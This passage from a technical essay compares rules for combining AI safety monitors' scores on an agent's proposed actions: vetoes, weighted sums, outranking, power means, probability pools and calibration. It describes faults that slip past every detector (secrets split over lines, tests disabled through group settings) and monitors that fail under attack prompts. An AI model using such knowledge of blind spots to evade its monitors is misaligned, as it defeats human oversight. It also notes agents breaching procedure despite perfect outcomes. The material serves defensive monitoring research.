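If A's weight is one third, the result is the ordinary average, 0.37. If B and C are so similar that the pair deserves no more weight than A, then A and the pair can each have a weight of 0.5. The result is then 0.5, which is enough to raise the alarm. B and C could still each have a weight of 0.45 on their own, so that an alarm from either one counts almost as much as an alarm from both. A weighted sum can't do this, because the weights of B and C would add up to 0.9 instead of 0.5.

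This flexibility requires many more weights, six for three monitors and 1,022 for ten. The Choquet integral is also still compensatory, and Figueira and colleagues note that it needs all scores to be on the same scale. The *Sugeno integral* uses minimums and maximums instead of multiplication and addition. Bouyssou and Marchant, who credit the result to three colleagues, show that with two categories the Sugeno integral can produce exactly the same verdicts as their model without vetoes. So when the choice is between allowing and blocking, it is another way to describe a list of sufficient coalitions.

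ELECTRE can adjust for two overlapping criteria with a coefficient that reduces their joint weight when both support a claim. If B and C together counted as 1.2 votes instead of two, support for the deletion would fall from 0.667 to 1.2 / 2.2 = 0.55, below the cutting level even without A's strong opposition. Figueira and colleagues recommend this adjustment only when few pairs of criteria interact. If many do, they would choose the criteria again.

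PROMETHEE, a related family of methods developed by Jean-Pierre Brans and colleagues, reintroduces compensation. For each pair of options, it rates how strongly one is preferable to the other on each criterion, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. An option's *net flow* is its average advantage over the other options minus their average advantage over it. If the boundary is the only other option and any difference above 0.1 counts as a full preference, the deletion wins on B and C and loses on A. Its net flow is positive (2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33), so it would pass. It would also pass if A's score were 1.0, because the method has no veto and A's score against the deletion can count for at most one third.

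### Nine sites for a nuclear power plant

In the 1970s, the analysts Keeney and Nair helped a public power company in Washington State compare nine possible sites for a nuclear plant. They used utility theory, in which an option's overall value combines its values on separate criteria. The six criteria were the health and safety of people nearby, the loss of salmon and related fish, other biological effects, social and economic effects, the appearance of the power lines, and cost.

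Roy and Bouyssou (1986), in *Comparison of two decision-aid models applied to a nuclear power plant*, repeated the analysis with ELECTRE III, which ranks options using the same ideas of concordance, discordance and credibility. They tried more than 100 sets of parameters to find conclusions that did not depend on any one set.

| Site | Rank by utility | Utility | Position in ELECTRE III |
|---|---|---|---|
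| S3 | 1 | 0.926 | First |
| S2 | 2 | 0.920 | Just behind S3 |
| S1 | 3 | 0.885 | Bottom group |
| S4 | 4 | 0.883 | Just behind S3 |
| S8 | 5 | 0.872 | Just behind S3 |
| S9 | 6 | 0.871 | Middle, unstable |
| S7 | 7 | 0.862 | Middle, unstable |
| S5 | 8 | 0.813 | Bottom group |
| S6 | 9 | 0.804 | Bottom group |

Both methods favoured S3 and ranked S5 and S6 near the bottom. S1 was among the best sites under utility theory, but ELECTRE III would have dropped it from further study. S1 did very well on four criteria but had the worst ratings on health and fish. Under utility theory, the four good results made up for the two bad ones. S8, which had no outstanding strengths or serious weaknesses, did better under ELECTRE III than under utility theory.

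Like the deletion, S1 did well on most criteria but badly on one that matters. The study confirms that the choice of rule can reverse a real recommendation, but it can't show which recommendation was right. A poor rating on health was also less alarming than it sounds. The index of how many people lived near each site ran from 0.011 to 0.057 on a utility scale that extended to 0.2, so even the worst of the nine sites lost less than a third of the available value on that criterion.

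Roy and Bouyssou were cautious about their result. They had no access to the power company's managers, so they had to choose the veto thresholds themselves and infer the weights from the earlier study. The results also depended on how they measured the loss of fish. They did not take the agreement on S3 as strong evidence that the methods usually agree, because S3 looked good on the available information and either method would be expected to favour such a site. They concluded that one problem may have several valid answers, depending on how much compensation the decision-maker will accept.

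### Parameters, cycles and noisy evidence

For each monitor, ELECTRE TRI needs a boundary score, three thresholds and a weight. It also needs one cutting level, which makes 16 numbers for three monitors, compared with four for a weighted sum. Mousseau and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to choose these values directly or to foresee their effects. Their software can infer the values from cases the user has already sorted. If everything else is fixed, about two cases per criterion are enough to infer the weights, or about six for three monitors.

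Inferring all the parameters at once is much harder. Bouyssou and Marchant point out that different sets of values may reproduce the same examples, and they suggest this is probably why analysts moved to inferring one type of parameter at a time. Two systems that agree on every past case could therefore disagree about the next one.

Roy answers that the parameters express a position the decision-maker has chosen and have no true values, and that the analyst should vary them and rely on the conclusions that don't change. A monitoring system could do the same by sending an action to review whenever varying the parameters within a plausible range changes the verdict. The two-threshold version in the bell-curve example is also easier to set up, because the company can choose both thresholds from the false-alarm rates they produce.

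Another common complaint is that outranking can lead to cycles, but this problem does not arise when ELECTRE TRI decides whether to allow one action, because the method compares each action with a fixed boundary and not with other actions. Cycles would be a serious problem for a system that has to choose between commands. Suppose an agent proposes three commands, X, Y and Z. Monitor A ranks them X, Y, Z from safest to most dangerous, B ranks them Y, Z, X, and C ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three monitors then rate X safer than Y, two rate Y safer than Z, and two rate Z safer than X, so majority support can't identify the safest command.

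The main objection to using outranking for monitors is that Roy and his colleagues designed it to combine values, whereas monitors give evidence about a single fact. A power company's concerns for fish and for cost are separate values, and neither is an imperfect measurement of the other. ELECTRE's thresholds allow for imprecision in each score, but they do not determine how much low scores from B and C should reduce confidence in A's high one.

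In the bell-curve example, suppose A's score just reaches its veto threshold, so the system blocks the action, while B and C give scores typical of harmless actions. If every monitor can detect every kind of harm, the three scores together lower the odds of harm by a factor of about 33, so the veto is a mistake. If each kind of harm is visible to only one monitor and the kinds are equally common, the same scores raise the odds by a factor of about five, and the veto may be justified.

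Later work on ELECTRE lets strong support weaken a veto. Figueira and colleagues describe a *counter-veto* threshold, which a criterion crosses when it favours an option by a very large margin. The more criteria cross it, the less the opposition reduces the claim's credibility. If B's and C's scores of 0.1 were low enough to cross it, the deletion's credibility would rise from 0.286 to 0.50, still below the cutting level of 0.6. Strong support should weaken a veto when the monitors give evidence about a single fact, but the size of this adjustment depends on the number of criteria that cross the threshold, not on how often each monitor is wrong.

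Bouyssou lists practical uses of outranking that include choosing a highway route, renovating metro stations and allocating grants. It is hard to show afterwards that one choice was correct in such cases, so the method's supporters judge it largely by whether it helps people reach and explain a decision. But investigators can often establish whether an agent's action was harmful, so a company could test outranking and a weighted sum on the same labelled actions, at the same false-alarm rate, and count how many harmful actions each one misses.

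## When a weighted sum and a veto give the same verdicts

If the threshold of a weighted sum is low enough, any single alarm will reach it, so the sum blocks exactly the same actions as an any-alarm rule. Zabolotnii proved how low the threshold has to be when each monitor reports only yes or no.

### The smallest weight sets the limit

Suppose each monitor reports 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence, and has a positive weight. The weighted sum blocks an action when the weights of the monitors that raise an alarm add up to at least t, a threshold above zero. A veto blocks an action when any monitor raises an alarm. If each monitor raises the only alarm on at least one case, the two rules agree on every case if and only if t is no higher than the smallest weight.

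If no monitor raises an alarm, the sum is zero and both rules allow the action. If t is no higher than the smallest weight, a single alarm reaches it and more alarms only add to the sum, so both rules block the action whenever there is an alarm. But if t is higher than some monitor's weight, and only that monitor raises an alarm, the weighted sum allows the action and the any-alarm rule blocks it.

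With weights of 0.45 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.25 for C, the threshold alone can turn the sum into several different rules.

| Threshold | Alarms that block the action |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | Any one |
| 0.30 | A alone, B alone, or any two |
| 0.45 | A alone, or B and C together |
| 0.60 | A together with B or C |
| 1.00 | All three |

The condition about lone alarms matters because a weighted sum that would miss one monitor's lone alarm can still match the veto if that monitor never raises an alarm alone. For example, if C raised an alarm only when A did, a threshold of 0.30 would also match the veto on every case.

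Besanson reached the same limit using approval scores between 0 and 1, where 0 is a veto. If one monitor vetoes an action, the action's highest possible total is the sum of the other monitors' weights. This *leave-one-out* sum is largest when the vetoing monitor has the smallest weight. A vetoed action can therefore pass if and only if the approval threshold is no higher than the total weight minus the smallest weight.

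A risk score is 1 minus the approval score, so if the weights sum to W, an approval threshold of a becomes a risk threshold of t = W − a. Besanson's condition for preserving every veto then becomes that t must be less than the smallest weight. The two results differ only when the total risk is exactly t, because Besanson's rule allows the action in that case and Zabolotnii's blocks it.

An earlier draft of Besanson's paper made the stronger claim that adding scores always weakens a veto. A reviewer refuted it with an example of three monitors, each with weight 1, and an approval threshold of 2.5. One veto leaves a total of at most 2, so no vetoed action reaches the threshold.

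### A test on 174 coding cases

Zabolotnii compared the rules on 174 constructed cases of file changes proposed by a coding agent. Of these, 87 contained a fault and 87 were harmless cases of the same types. The correct verdict was to block 63 of the faulty changes, such as encoded passwords and file paths that led outside the permitted directory, and to send the other 24, which quietly disabled tests, to a person for review.

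The any-alarm rule and the weighted sum both used yes-or-no signals from three detectors, which covered file boundaries, secrets and tests. A third system checked only whether the declared path and the format of the change were acceptable.

| Rule | Allowed, of 63 to block | Allowed, of 24 to review | Stopped, of 87 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, example settings | 56 | 24 | 0 |
| Sum, tuned in hindsight | 0 | 0 | 2 |
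| Any alarm | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Path and format check | 38 | 24 | 0 |

The example settings were weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, taken from an introduction in a software vendor's documentation. With these settings, a single alarm cannot block anything. Renaming a test file was the only type of fault that could set off two detectors, for a total of 0.70, and all seven faults that the sum caught were of that type.

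The tuned sum gave the same verdict as the any-alarm rule on every case. Both stopped the same two harmless changes, which contained encoded text that looked like a secret. Zabolotnii tried 114 combinations of weights and thresholds. Only the 30 with thresholds of 0.25 or less matched the any-alarm rule on every case, as expected from the proof.

The difference between 56 and 0 is therefore due to a badly chosen threshold rather than addition itself. The proof gives a suitable threshold without any labelled cases, so finding one does not require tuning in hindsight.

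A company that wants a veto still has good reasons to write it as one. Changing the weights has no effect on the verdicts as long as every weight is at least as large as the threshold, so there is little point in choosing them. The weighted sum can also easily stop matching the veto by accident. With four equally weighted monitors whose weights add up to 1, a threshold of 0.25 lets any one monitor block. Adding a fifth lowers each weight to 0.20, and a lone alarm no longer blocks.

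### Faults that no detector covers

Zabolotnii wrote the 174 cases, then revised the test detector after seeing the first results. In that first run, the any-alarm rule and the tuned sum both allowed seven of the 24 changes that needed review. The zeros in the table come from a second run on the same cases, so they are weak evidence of how the detectors would handle new faults.

To find out, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex write another 124 cases, made up of 79 faults and 45 harmless changes. Codex had access only to the policy and a public description of the three checks, not to the detectors or the earlier results.

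The any-alarm rule allowed 35 of the 79 faults and stopped one harmless change. The tuned weighted sum gave the same verdicts. With the example settings, the sum allowed 78 faults. Zabolotnii then examined the 35 faults that the any-alarm rule had allowed.

| Reason for the miss | Faults |
|---|---|
| The test setup failed to create a link that the fault depended on | 2 |
| The secret was a placeholder that the detector ignores by design | 11 |
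| The change weakened a check inside a test, which another tool should catch | 6 |
| The fault was within the detectors' remit | 16 |

The detectors missed 16 of the 62 faults that remain after leaving out the 17 in the second and third rows (26%, 95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). Seven of the 16 were passwords or keys in forms the detector did not recognise, such as fragments spread over several lines. Another eight faults disabled tests through settings that affect a whole group of tests, and one used unusual characters in a file path.

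No combining rule could have caught the 16 faults in Zabolotnii's test, because all three signals were zero, as they are for a harmless change. A better detector would have helped. Similarly, in one run of Besanson's experiment, 329 decisions relied on planted values that were wrong but plausible. None of the three controls could detect such values, and the combined system caught none of them.

The study has other limits. Zabolotnii designed both the checks and the correct answers for the first set. The detector code is private, so other researchers cannot rerun that part. Each case represents a different way of causing a fault, so the counts are not estimates of how often such faults occur in real work. Every signal was yes or no, which is the most important limit for choosing a rule.

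### Why graded scores make the choice real

Three yes-or-no monitors can produce eight sets of signals, which we can picture as the corners of a cube. An any-alarm rule separates the corner with no alarms from the other seven. A weighted sum divides the cube with a plane, and a plane can cut off that corner.

Graded scores can fall anywhere inside the cube. If each monitor raises an alarm at 0.8, an any-alarm rule allows every action inside a smaller cube with sides of 0.8, and no single plane can match that cube's three outer faces. An average blocks an action with scores of 0.8, 0 and 0 only if its threshold is about 0.27 or lower. It would then also block an action that all three monitors scored at 0.3, well below the level at which any of them raises an alarm.

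Besanson's condition holds for graded scores, but it guarantees a veto only for the maximum risk score of 1. In Besanson's system, a monitor can also hold an action for a person to review, which has a risk score of 0.75. When Besanson counted these holds as vetoes in a test with random weights, the condition gave the wrong answer in 25 of 800 combinations. The threshold would have to be below three-quarters of the smallest weight to guarantee that these holds also work as vetoes.

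A small study by de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, illustrates how much the rules' verdicts can differ. Six language-model reviewers with different specialties assessed six designs for a protocol that lets computers agree even when some of them are faulty. The system accepted none of the designs when any reviewer could veto, and all six when the rule was an average risk score of 0.4 or less. The study didn't test which designs deserved to be accepted, and a lower cutoff for the average would have accepted fewer.

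### Power means as degrees of compensation

A *power mean* gives a range of rules between the average and the maximum. It raises each risk score r to a power p, takes the weighted average, and then takes the p-th root:

M = (w₁r₁ᵖ + w₂r₂ᵖ + w₃r₃ᵖ)^(1/p),

with weights that add up to 1. At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As p grows, the highest score counts for more, and the result approaches the maximum. Blocking when the maximum reaches a threshold is an any-alarm rule with the same threshold for every monitor.

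The table applies this to the deletion, which A scores at 0.9 and B and C each score at 0.1. The last column shows how the rule treats moderate scores from several monitors if the threshold is just low enough to block scores of 0.8, 0 and 0.

| Power | Combined score for the deletion | Score that blocks if all three monitors give it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
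| 10 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verdict on the deletion changes from allow to block at a power of about 1.8.

da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe the power as a dial between full compensation and none. They measure compensation by how much one score must change to offset a small change in another. For risk scores from A and B with equal weights, this rate is (r_A / r_B)^(p − 1). At scores of 0.9 and 0.1, B's score has to fall by the same amount as A's rises when the power is 1, nine times as much when it is 2, and 81 times as much when it is 3.

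They also compared 17 methods on invented data for ten countries. Most methods gave similar rankings, which differed mainly for countries that did well on some measures and badly on others. The monitors' scores for the deletion are uneven in the same way. If three monitors all score an action at 0.37, the combined score is 0.37 at every power.

For yes-or-no signals, changing the power has the same effect as changing the threshold. Raising 0 or 1 to a power leaves it unchanged, so a power mean reaches t exactly when the weighted sum reaches tᵖ. With Zabolotnii's example weights and a threshold of 0.6, a power of 3 would have been enough to match the veto, because 0.6³ = 0.216 is below the smallest weight.

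A power mean of graded scores is a weighted sum of scores that have first been stretched so that high ones count for more. Converting each score to 0 or 1 at its monitor's threshold is a more extreme version of the same step, and adding the results can reproduce a veto exactly. So supporters of sums and supporters of vetoes may disagree only about how to transform the scores before adding them.

### Where the maximum wins and where the average wins

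Several studies have compared ways of pooling graded scores, but most pool scores from different parts of one text or run. Taking the maximum works well when one part contains nearly all the evidence. *FLARE* (2026) scores small units of program code for likely faults and uses the scores to help a language model repair the program. Using the highest score on each line instead of the average raised the share of problems solved from 59.4% to 65.1% on one benchmark and from 62.5% to 69.7% on another. Kramár and colleagues also designed one of their probes to use the highest-scoring tokens, because averaging over a long prompt can dilute a short harmful passage.

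Averaging does better when several models assess the same thing. *DataShield* (2026) combines risk scores from several language models to find harmful examples in training data. With the same number of interventions for each rule, averaging gave lower harm scores than the maximum or the minimum for all four models tested. For Qwen3 4B, filtering whole examples gave a harm score of 16.1 with averaging and 27.9 with the maximum.

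*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored each step of a run and found that the best way to combine the scores varied by task. Taking the maximum was best or tied for best on only 3 of 13 datasets. Averaging the three highest scores worked better on arithmetic problems, where a wrong answer slightly disturbed several steps. The maximum still worked well on agent tasks, where most of the evidence came from a single step at which the agent gave up.

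These results fit the earlier likelihood-ratio calculations for shared and specialised evidence, but none of the studies compares separate monitors that judge an agent's action before the agent takes it.

### An average with a limit on what it can hide

Some systems combine a weighted average with a veto for certain checks. AgentPex, described by Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) in *Willful Disobedience*, extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks whether the agent followed them. Seven language-model evaluators score each session from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better compliance. Critical checks have a weight of 3, important ones 2, and the rest 1. The final score is the weighted average or the lowest critical score, whichever is lower. In terms of risk, that is

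R = max(highest critical risk, weighted average risk).

In one session, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings but made inappropriate comments and skipped a final check. A benchmark that scored only the outcome gave it full marks. AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100, because a critical check on the agent's messages scored 85 and the other results could not raise the total above that.

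For the deletion, the result depends on which monitors are critical. If A is critical, the combined risk is 0.9 whatever B and C report. If only B is critical, with a weight of 3 against 1 each for A and C, the average is 0.26 and A's warning has little effect. If all three are critical, the combined risk is the highest score, because an average can never exceed it. For the same reason, several moderate warnings cannot add up to a serious one under this rule, although they can when a system adds log likelihood ratios.

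Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 customer-service sessions. Of 58 sessions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome, 48 contained at least one breach of procedure. Sharma and colleagues did not compare the capped score with a plain average, so their results do not show how much the cap contributes. They warn that one mistake can lower several scores if the extracted rules overlap. AgentPex takes about 139 seconds per session, so it is better suited to later review than to blocking.

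Other designs put the veto outside the score. *Epi-Logic* (2026) adds up seven measures of whether an agent's assumptions still fit its situation, but a breach of a fixed rule triggers intervention directly. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) uses a geometric mean to judge whether an agent is ready for release, then applies separate blocking rules. Outranking is another hybrid, with a veto that applies only to strong objections.

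### An experiment that could settle it

Zabolotnii proposes a study of real tasks. Two qualified reviewers would label the agent's actions, and researchers would then insert one planned fault into a copy of each task. They would give every system the same detectors and count the harmful actions it allows, the harmless actions it refuses, its review requests and its delays.

To compare sums with vetoes, the researchers would also need to save every monitor's graded score before applying any threshold. They could then apply every rule to the same scores, including power means from the average (exponent 1) to the maximum, a fitted weighted sum, a veto with separate thresholds, and hybrids such as AgentPex's. Each rule would get the same false-alarm budget, and its thresholds would be set on a separate set of harmless actions and then frozen. The comparison has to be made at low false-alarm rates,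 because a monitor that ranks actions well can still give few useful alarms at those rates. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes this problem in earlier work on agents.

Low scores from some monitors would be useful evidence against a high score from another if detection were highest at a power near 1, but they would mostly make real warnings easier to miss if detection kept improving as the power rose and the combined score approached the highest individual score.

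The experiment would need many more harmful actions than companies usually have. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are caught only by the veto and 5% only by the sum. Researchers would need about 470 harmful actions for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about nine times the 52 real cases that Anthropic used to test its classifier.

The choice of faults could also determine in advance which method does better, because the veto does better on faults that only one monitor can detect and the sum does better on faults that all of them can detect. The researchers would therefore have to report results for the two kinds separately and use records of real incidents to estimate how common each is.

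## Whether scores from different monitors can be compared

Researchers who apply every combining rule to the same graded scores still have to decide whether 0.9 from one monitor means the same as 0.9 from another. That decision strongly affects the verdicts of some rules but hardly affects those of others.

### What each rule needs from the scale

A weighted sum needs a common unit because it offsets a rise in one monitor's score against a fall in another's. Blocking on the highest score, with one threshold for all monitors, also needs comparable scales. An any-alarm rule can use scores on different scales if each monitor has its own threshold, so one threshold can be 0.3 and another 0.8, though someone still has to choose each one well. An ordered rule likewise needs only thresholds for blocking and clearing. Outranking needs both thresholds and voting weights, and its graded version also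 uses the distance between a score and the thresholds.

Suppose someone replaces B's scores with percentiles, so that 0.60 means B rated 60% of past actions as less risky. B still ranks actions in the same order. But B gives most actions very low scores, so its 0.10 for the deletion becomes 0.60. Its threshold for clearing an action moves from 0.20 to 0.75, and its threshold for blocking one moves from 0.80 to 0.99. A's 0.9 and C's 0.1 stay the same.

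| | B's original scores | B's percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| B's score for the deletion | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Average, threshold 0.5 | Allow | Block |
| Any alarm | Block | Block |
| Ordered, B first | Allow | Allow |
| Alarms from two of three | Allow | Allow |

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) combines three signals with different scales to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The first is a percentile for how closely a protein's sequence resembles known toxins, the second is a hazard score from five language models, and the third measures how similar the protein's written description is to descriptions of toxins. All three run from 0 to 1, but they do not share a common unit.

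Even when both scores are probabilities, they may not be comparable if the monitors were trained on different proportions of harmful actions. Suppose half of A's training examples were harmful but only 1% of B's were, and A gives an action 0.9 while B gives it 0.3. A's odds of harm rose from 1:1 to 9:1, a factor of 9. B's rose from 1:99 to 3:7, a factor of about 42, so B's lower score is stronger evidence of harm. *Combining probabilities* (Bailer-Jones and Smith, 2011), a technical note for the Gaia astronomy mission, shows how to remove a classifier's built-in base rate and substitute another.

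Adding log likelihood ratios avoids the problem of scale, because each ratio depends only on how often harmful actions get a certain output compared with harmless ones. If a monitor gave 0.60 wherever it now gives 0.10, the ratio for that output would stay the same. But the ratios have to be estimated, and the estimates will contain errors.

### How errors spread through sums and products

*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) compared ways to combine classifiers that each give a probability for every class. With two equally common classes, harmful and harmless, the *product rule* multiplies the monitors' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the larger product. The *sum rule* adds the probabilities and picks the class with the larger sum.

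The product rule is correct if the monitors' errors are independent and their probabilities are accurate. Kittler and colleagues derived the sum rule from it by also assuming that no monitor's probability is far from the base rate. If each probability is the base rate times (1 + δ), with every δ small, then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃.

The sum rule therefore rests on stronger assumptions, but it is less sensitive to mistakes in the probabilities. If monitor i should report pᵢ and reports pᵢ + eᵢ, the errors multiply the two results by roughly

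- 1 + e₁/p₁ + e₂/p₂ + e₃/p₃ for the product
- 1 + (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃) for the sum.

Suppose the correct probabilities of harm are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.02, and the third monitor reports 0.01. That error of one percentage point halves the product of the three scores but lowers their sum by only about 1%.

Kittler and colleagues tested the rules on 2,213 handwritten digits, using four classifiers. They also tested them on identity checks that combined a voice recording with front and side views of the face. For the identity checks, the table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal.

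| Rule | Digits read correctly | Identity checks, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 94.77% | 1.4% |
| Product | 84.69% | 1.4% |
| Minimum | 86.00% | 4.5% |
| Maximum | 93.93% | 12.2% |
| Majority vote | 97.96% | Not tested |
| Sum | 98.05% | 0.7% |
| Median | 98.19% | 1.2% |

Multiplying the classifiers' probabilities did worse on digits than using any single classifier, because one zero makes the whole product zero. For one image of a 0, three classifiers gave the correct digit probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00, and the fourth gave it 0.00. The average is 0.74, but the product is zero. When one of the classifiers found no stored shape that matched an image, it gave all ten digits a probability of zero, so the product's poor result is partly due to the researchers recording a missing answer as zero.

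The majority vote, which needs no common unit, read only two fewer digits correctly than the sum. The identity results are less reliable because there were only 37 people to accept, so one mistaken rejection would raise the false rejection rate by 2.7 percentage points.

*Combining multiple classifiers by averaging or by multiplying?* (Tax, Breukelen and colleagues, 2000) compares the two rules. Multiplying can work well with suitable classifiers. *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers* (van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues, 1998) reports the best results from the mean, the median and the product. The product was best for linear classifiers and the median for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which judge an image by the most similar stored examples. The product may suit nearest-neighbour classifiers less well because they can easily give the right class a score of zero, when none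 of those examples belongs to it, and one zero makes the whole product zero.

*On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proved that arithmetic and geometric means give the same decisions when there are only two monitors and two classes. If p₁ and p₂ are the monitors' probabilities for one class, the geometric mean favours that class when p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This simplifies to p₁ + p₂ > 1, which is the same as an average above 0.5. With three monitors, the two rules can disagree.

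### Linear and logarithmic pools

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. A *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the odds, using weights that add up to 1. Multiplying the odds is the same calculation with every weight equal to 1. The table applies all three methods to a harmful-or-harmless verdict, with equal weights and even odds before any monitor reports.

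| Monitors' probabilities of harm | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.999, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Raising A's probability from 0.9 to 0.999 hardly affects the linear pool but reverses the verdict of the other two. The reversal is right if A is wrong only once in a thousand times when it outputs 0.999, but it is a serious error if A is overconfident.

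In the last row, one reported zero clears the action even though the other two monitors score it as dangerous. A logarithmic pool thus lets any single monitor clear an action by reporting 0 or block it by reporting 1, regardless of the other scores. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, point out that the calculation breaks down if one source reports 0 and another reports 1. They suggest limiting all probabilities to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. The other scores can then override an extreme one, but it still counts heavily. When the odds are multiplied, one report of 0.001 outweighs three reports of 0.9.

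Dietrich and List (*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, 2014) argue that the choice between the last two methods depends on what information the sources share. If three monitors read the same transcript and each gives 0.7, their agreement adds no information and the combined score should stay at 0.7. If each bases its 0.7 on separate evidence, the combined score should be higher, and multiplying the odds gives 0.93. For a fixed set of monitors with equal weights, however, the two methods always rank actions identically, so they give the same verdicts at thresholds with the same false-alarm rate.

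*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool, which averages probabilities, for cases where one source is roughly right and nobody knows which. Allard and colleagues think that assumption poorly describes sources that each have partial information about the same object. In their simulations of geological data, the logarithmic pool predicted best and the linear pool worst. Kittler and colleagues found nearly the opposite with digit classifiers, probably because the classifiers' probabilities were often badly wrong, whereas the simulations came from known statistical models.

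### Calibration curves, fitted weights and conformal thresholds

A calibration curve converts a monitor's raw score into the rate at which past actions with that score were harmful. *Classifier Conditional Posterior Probabilities*, by Duin and Tax, studies this kind of conversion for classifiers that do not produce probabilities. A company should fit a curve to each monitor before combining the scores. Fitting an increasing curve to the combined score afterwards makes that score easier to interpret but cannot change which actions rank as most dangerous.

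Estimating the curve requires harmful examples across the full range of scores. Anthropic's 52 real harmful actions would be enough for a rough estimate at one threshold, where a measured detection rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. But if someone divided the scores into ten bands and five of the 52 actions fell into one band, the true share of harmful actions that score in that band could be anywhere from about 3% to 21%. Setting a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate requires only harmless actions, which are plentiful.

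If none of the 52 falls into a band, the estimated probability for that band should not be zero. *Multiplication of Learned Probabilities is Dangerous* recommends averaging over the probabilities that are plausible given the data, instead of using the one that fits best. If all probabilities were equally plausible beforehand, the estimate is 1/54, or about 1.9%, which removes the accidental veto.

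A logistic combination can estimate the exchange rates between scores from labelled examples. Hasan calculates the risk of a DNA order as

S = σ(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + b),

where the s are the three signals, the w are their weights, b is a constant and σ converts log odds into a probability. Hasan fits the weights, drops the signal with the most negative weight, and refits until no weight is negative. A higher score from any signal can then never reduce the combined risk. With few harmful examples, though, a useful monitor could get a negative weight by chance and drop out altogether. The formula also treats every step of 0.1 in a signal as equally important, so it can correct for a monitor with a larger unit but not for one whose scale is stretched unevenly, as B's was.

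Hasan sampled 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins and tested the system on ten groups of venomous animals, including scorpions and cone snails, each time leaving the tested group out of the training data. The system caught all 138 toxins. Sequence similarity carried almost no information about unfamiliar groups but still received a small positive weight, and including it raised the average false-alarm rate from 0% to 0.5%. The task may have been unusually easy, because the hazard labels came from a keyword in the same public annotations that the language models used as evidence.

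Hasan sets the threshold by *conformal risk control*, which uses labelled harmful examples to limit the expected miss rate. If the threshold would miss m of n such examples, the method requires

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable miss rate, and chooses the highest threshold that meets this condition. The method works for any combined score, whatever its unit. With 52 harmful examples, the lowest limit it can guarantee is 1/53, or about 1.9%, even if the threshold misses none of them. A limit of 0.1% needs at least 999 examples.

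The guarantee covers misses but not false alarms. When Hasan used sequence similarity alone with a limit of 5%, the threshold had to be so low that the system flagged every harmless protein.

### When the traffic changes

These remedies all assume that new actions resemble the labelled ones. If only the share of harmful actions changes, the probabilities are easy to correct. In Hasan's sample, one protein in three was hazardous. If a curve fitted to a sample with that share of harmful actions gives an action a 90% probability of being harmful, but only one action in 1,000 is harmful in practice, the corrected probability is 1.8%. Each monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same at a given threshold, so rules that use a separate threshold for each monitor need no correction unless the company wants a different balance of errors.

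New kinds of harmful or harmless action are harder to handle. The conformal guarantee no longer holds when the test uses a group of animals that was absent from the training data. The limit on the expected miss rate then becomes α plus the *total variation distance* between the old and new scores. That distance is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities that a score falls in any given range or collection of ranges. Hasan estimated it at 0.19 to 0.44, which raised the limit from 5% to between 24% and 49%. The estimate is approximate, so the true limit could be higher or lower.

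A company can try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. The method sets these weights using the probabilities from a second classifier, trained to tell old examples from new ones. Leong found that for three of four safety classifiers, the second classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old example got the same minimum weight and the adjustment had no effect, without any visible error. Compressing the data to 32 dimensions first raised coverage (the share of cases in which the system's set of possible labels included the right one) by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another, though Leong tested this on only one type of change.

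Separate thresholds are easier to update because nearly all recent traffic is harmless, so a company can reset them with few new labels. Until it does, a single faulty monitor affects an any-alarm rule more than it affects an average. If three independent monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 1% and one drifts to 20%, the combined rate rises from 3% to 22%. If one monitor's scores all rise by 0.1, the average of the three rises by only about 0.03.

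### When a monitor returns nothing

A monitor may time out, crash or return text that the software cannot read. Leong describes language models that used their whole output limit on hidden reasoning, after which the software recorded a default score for the empty reply. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid scores in 100 attempts. For half of its replies to be valid, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on simple harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with added attack text. The attacked prompts were also longer, so their harmfulness may not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the monitor would fail most often on the attacked harmful prompts, which are the most important to score.

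Suppose A fails to score the deletion, while B and C still give it 0.1. The table shows the verdict for three ways of recording the failure.

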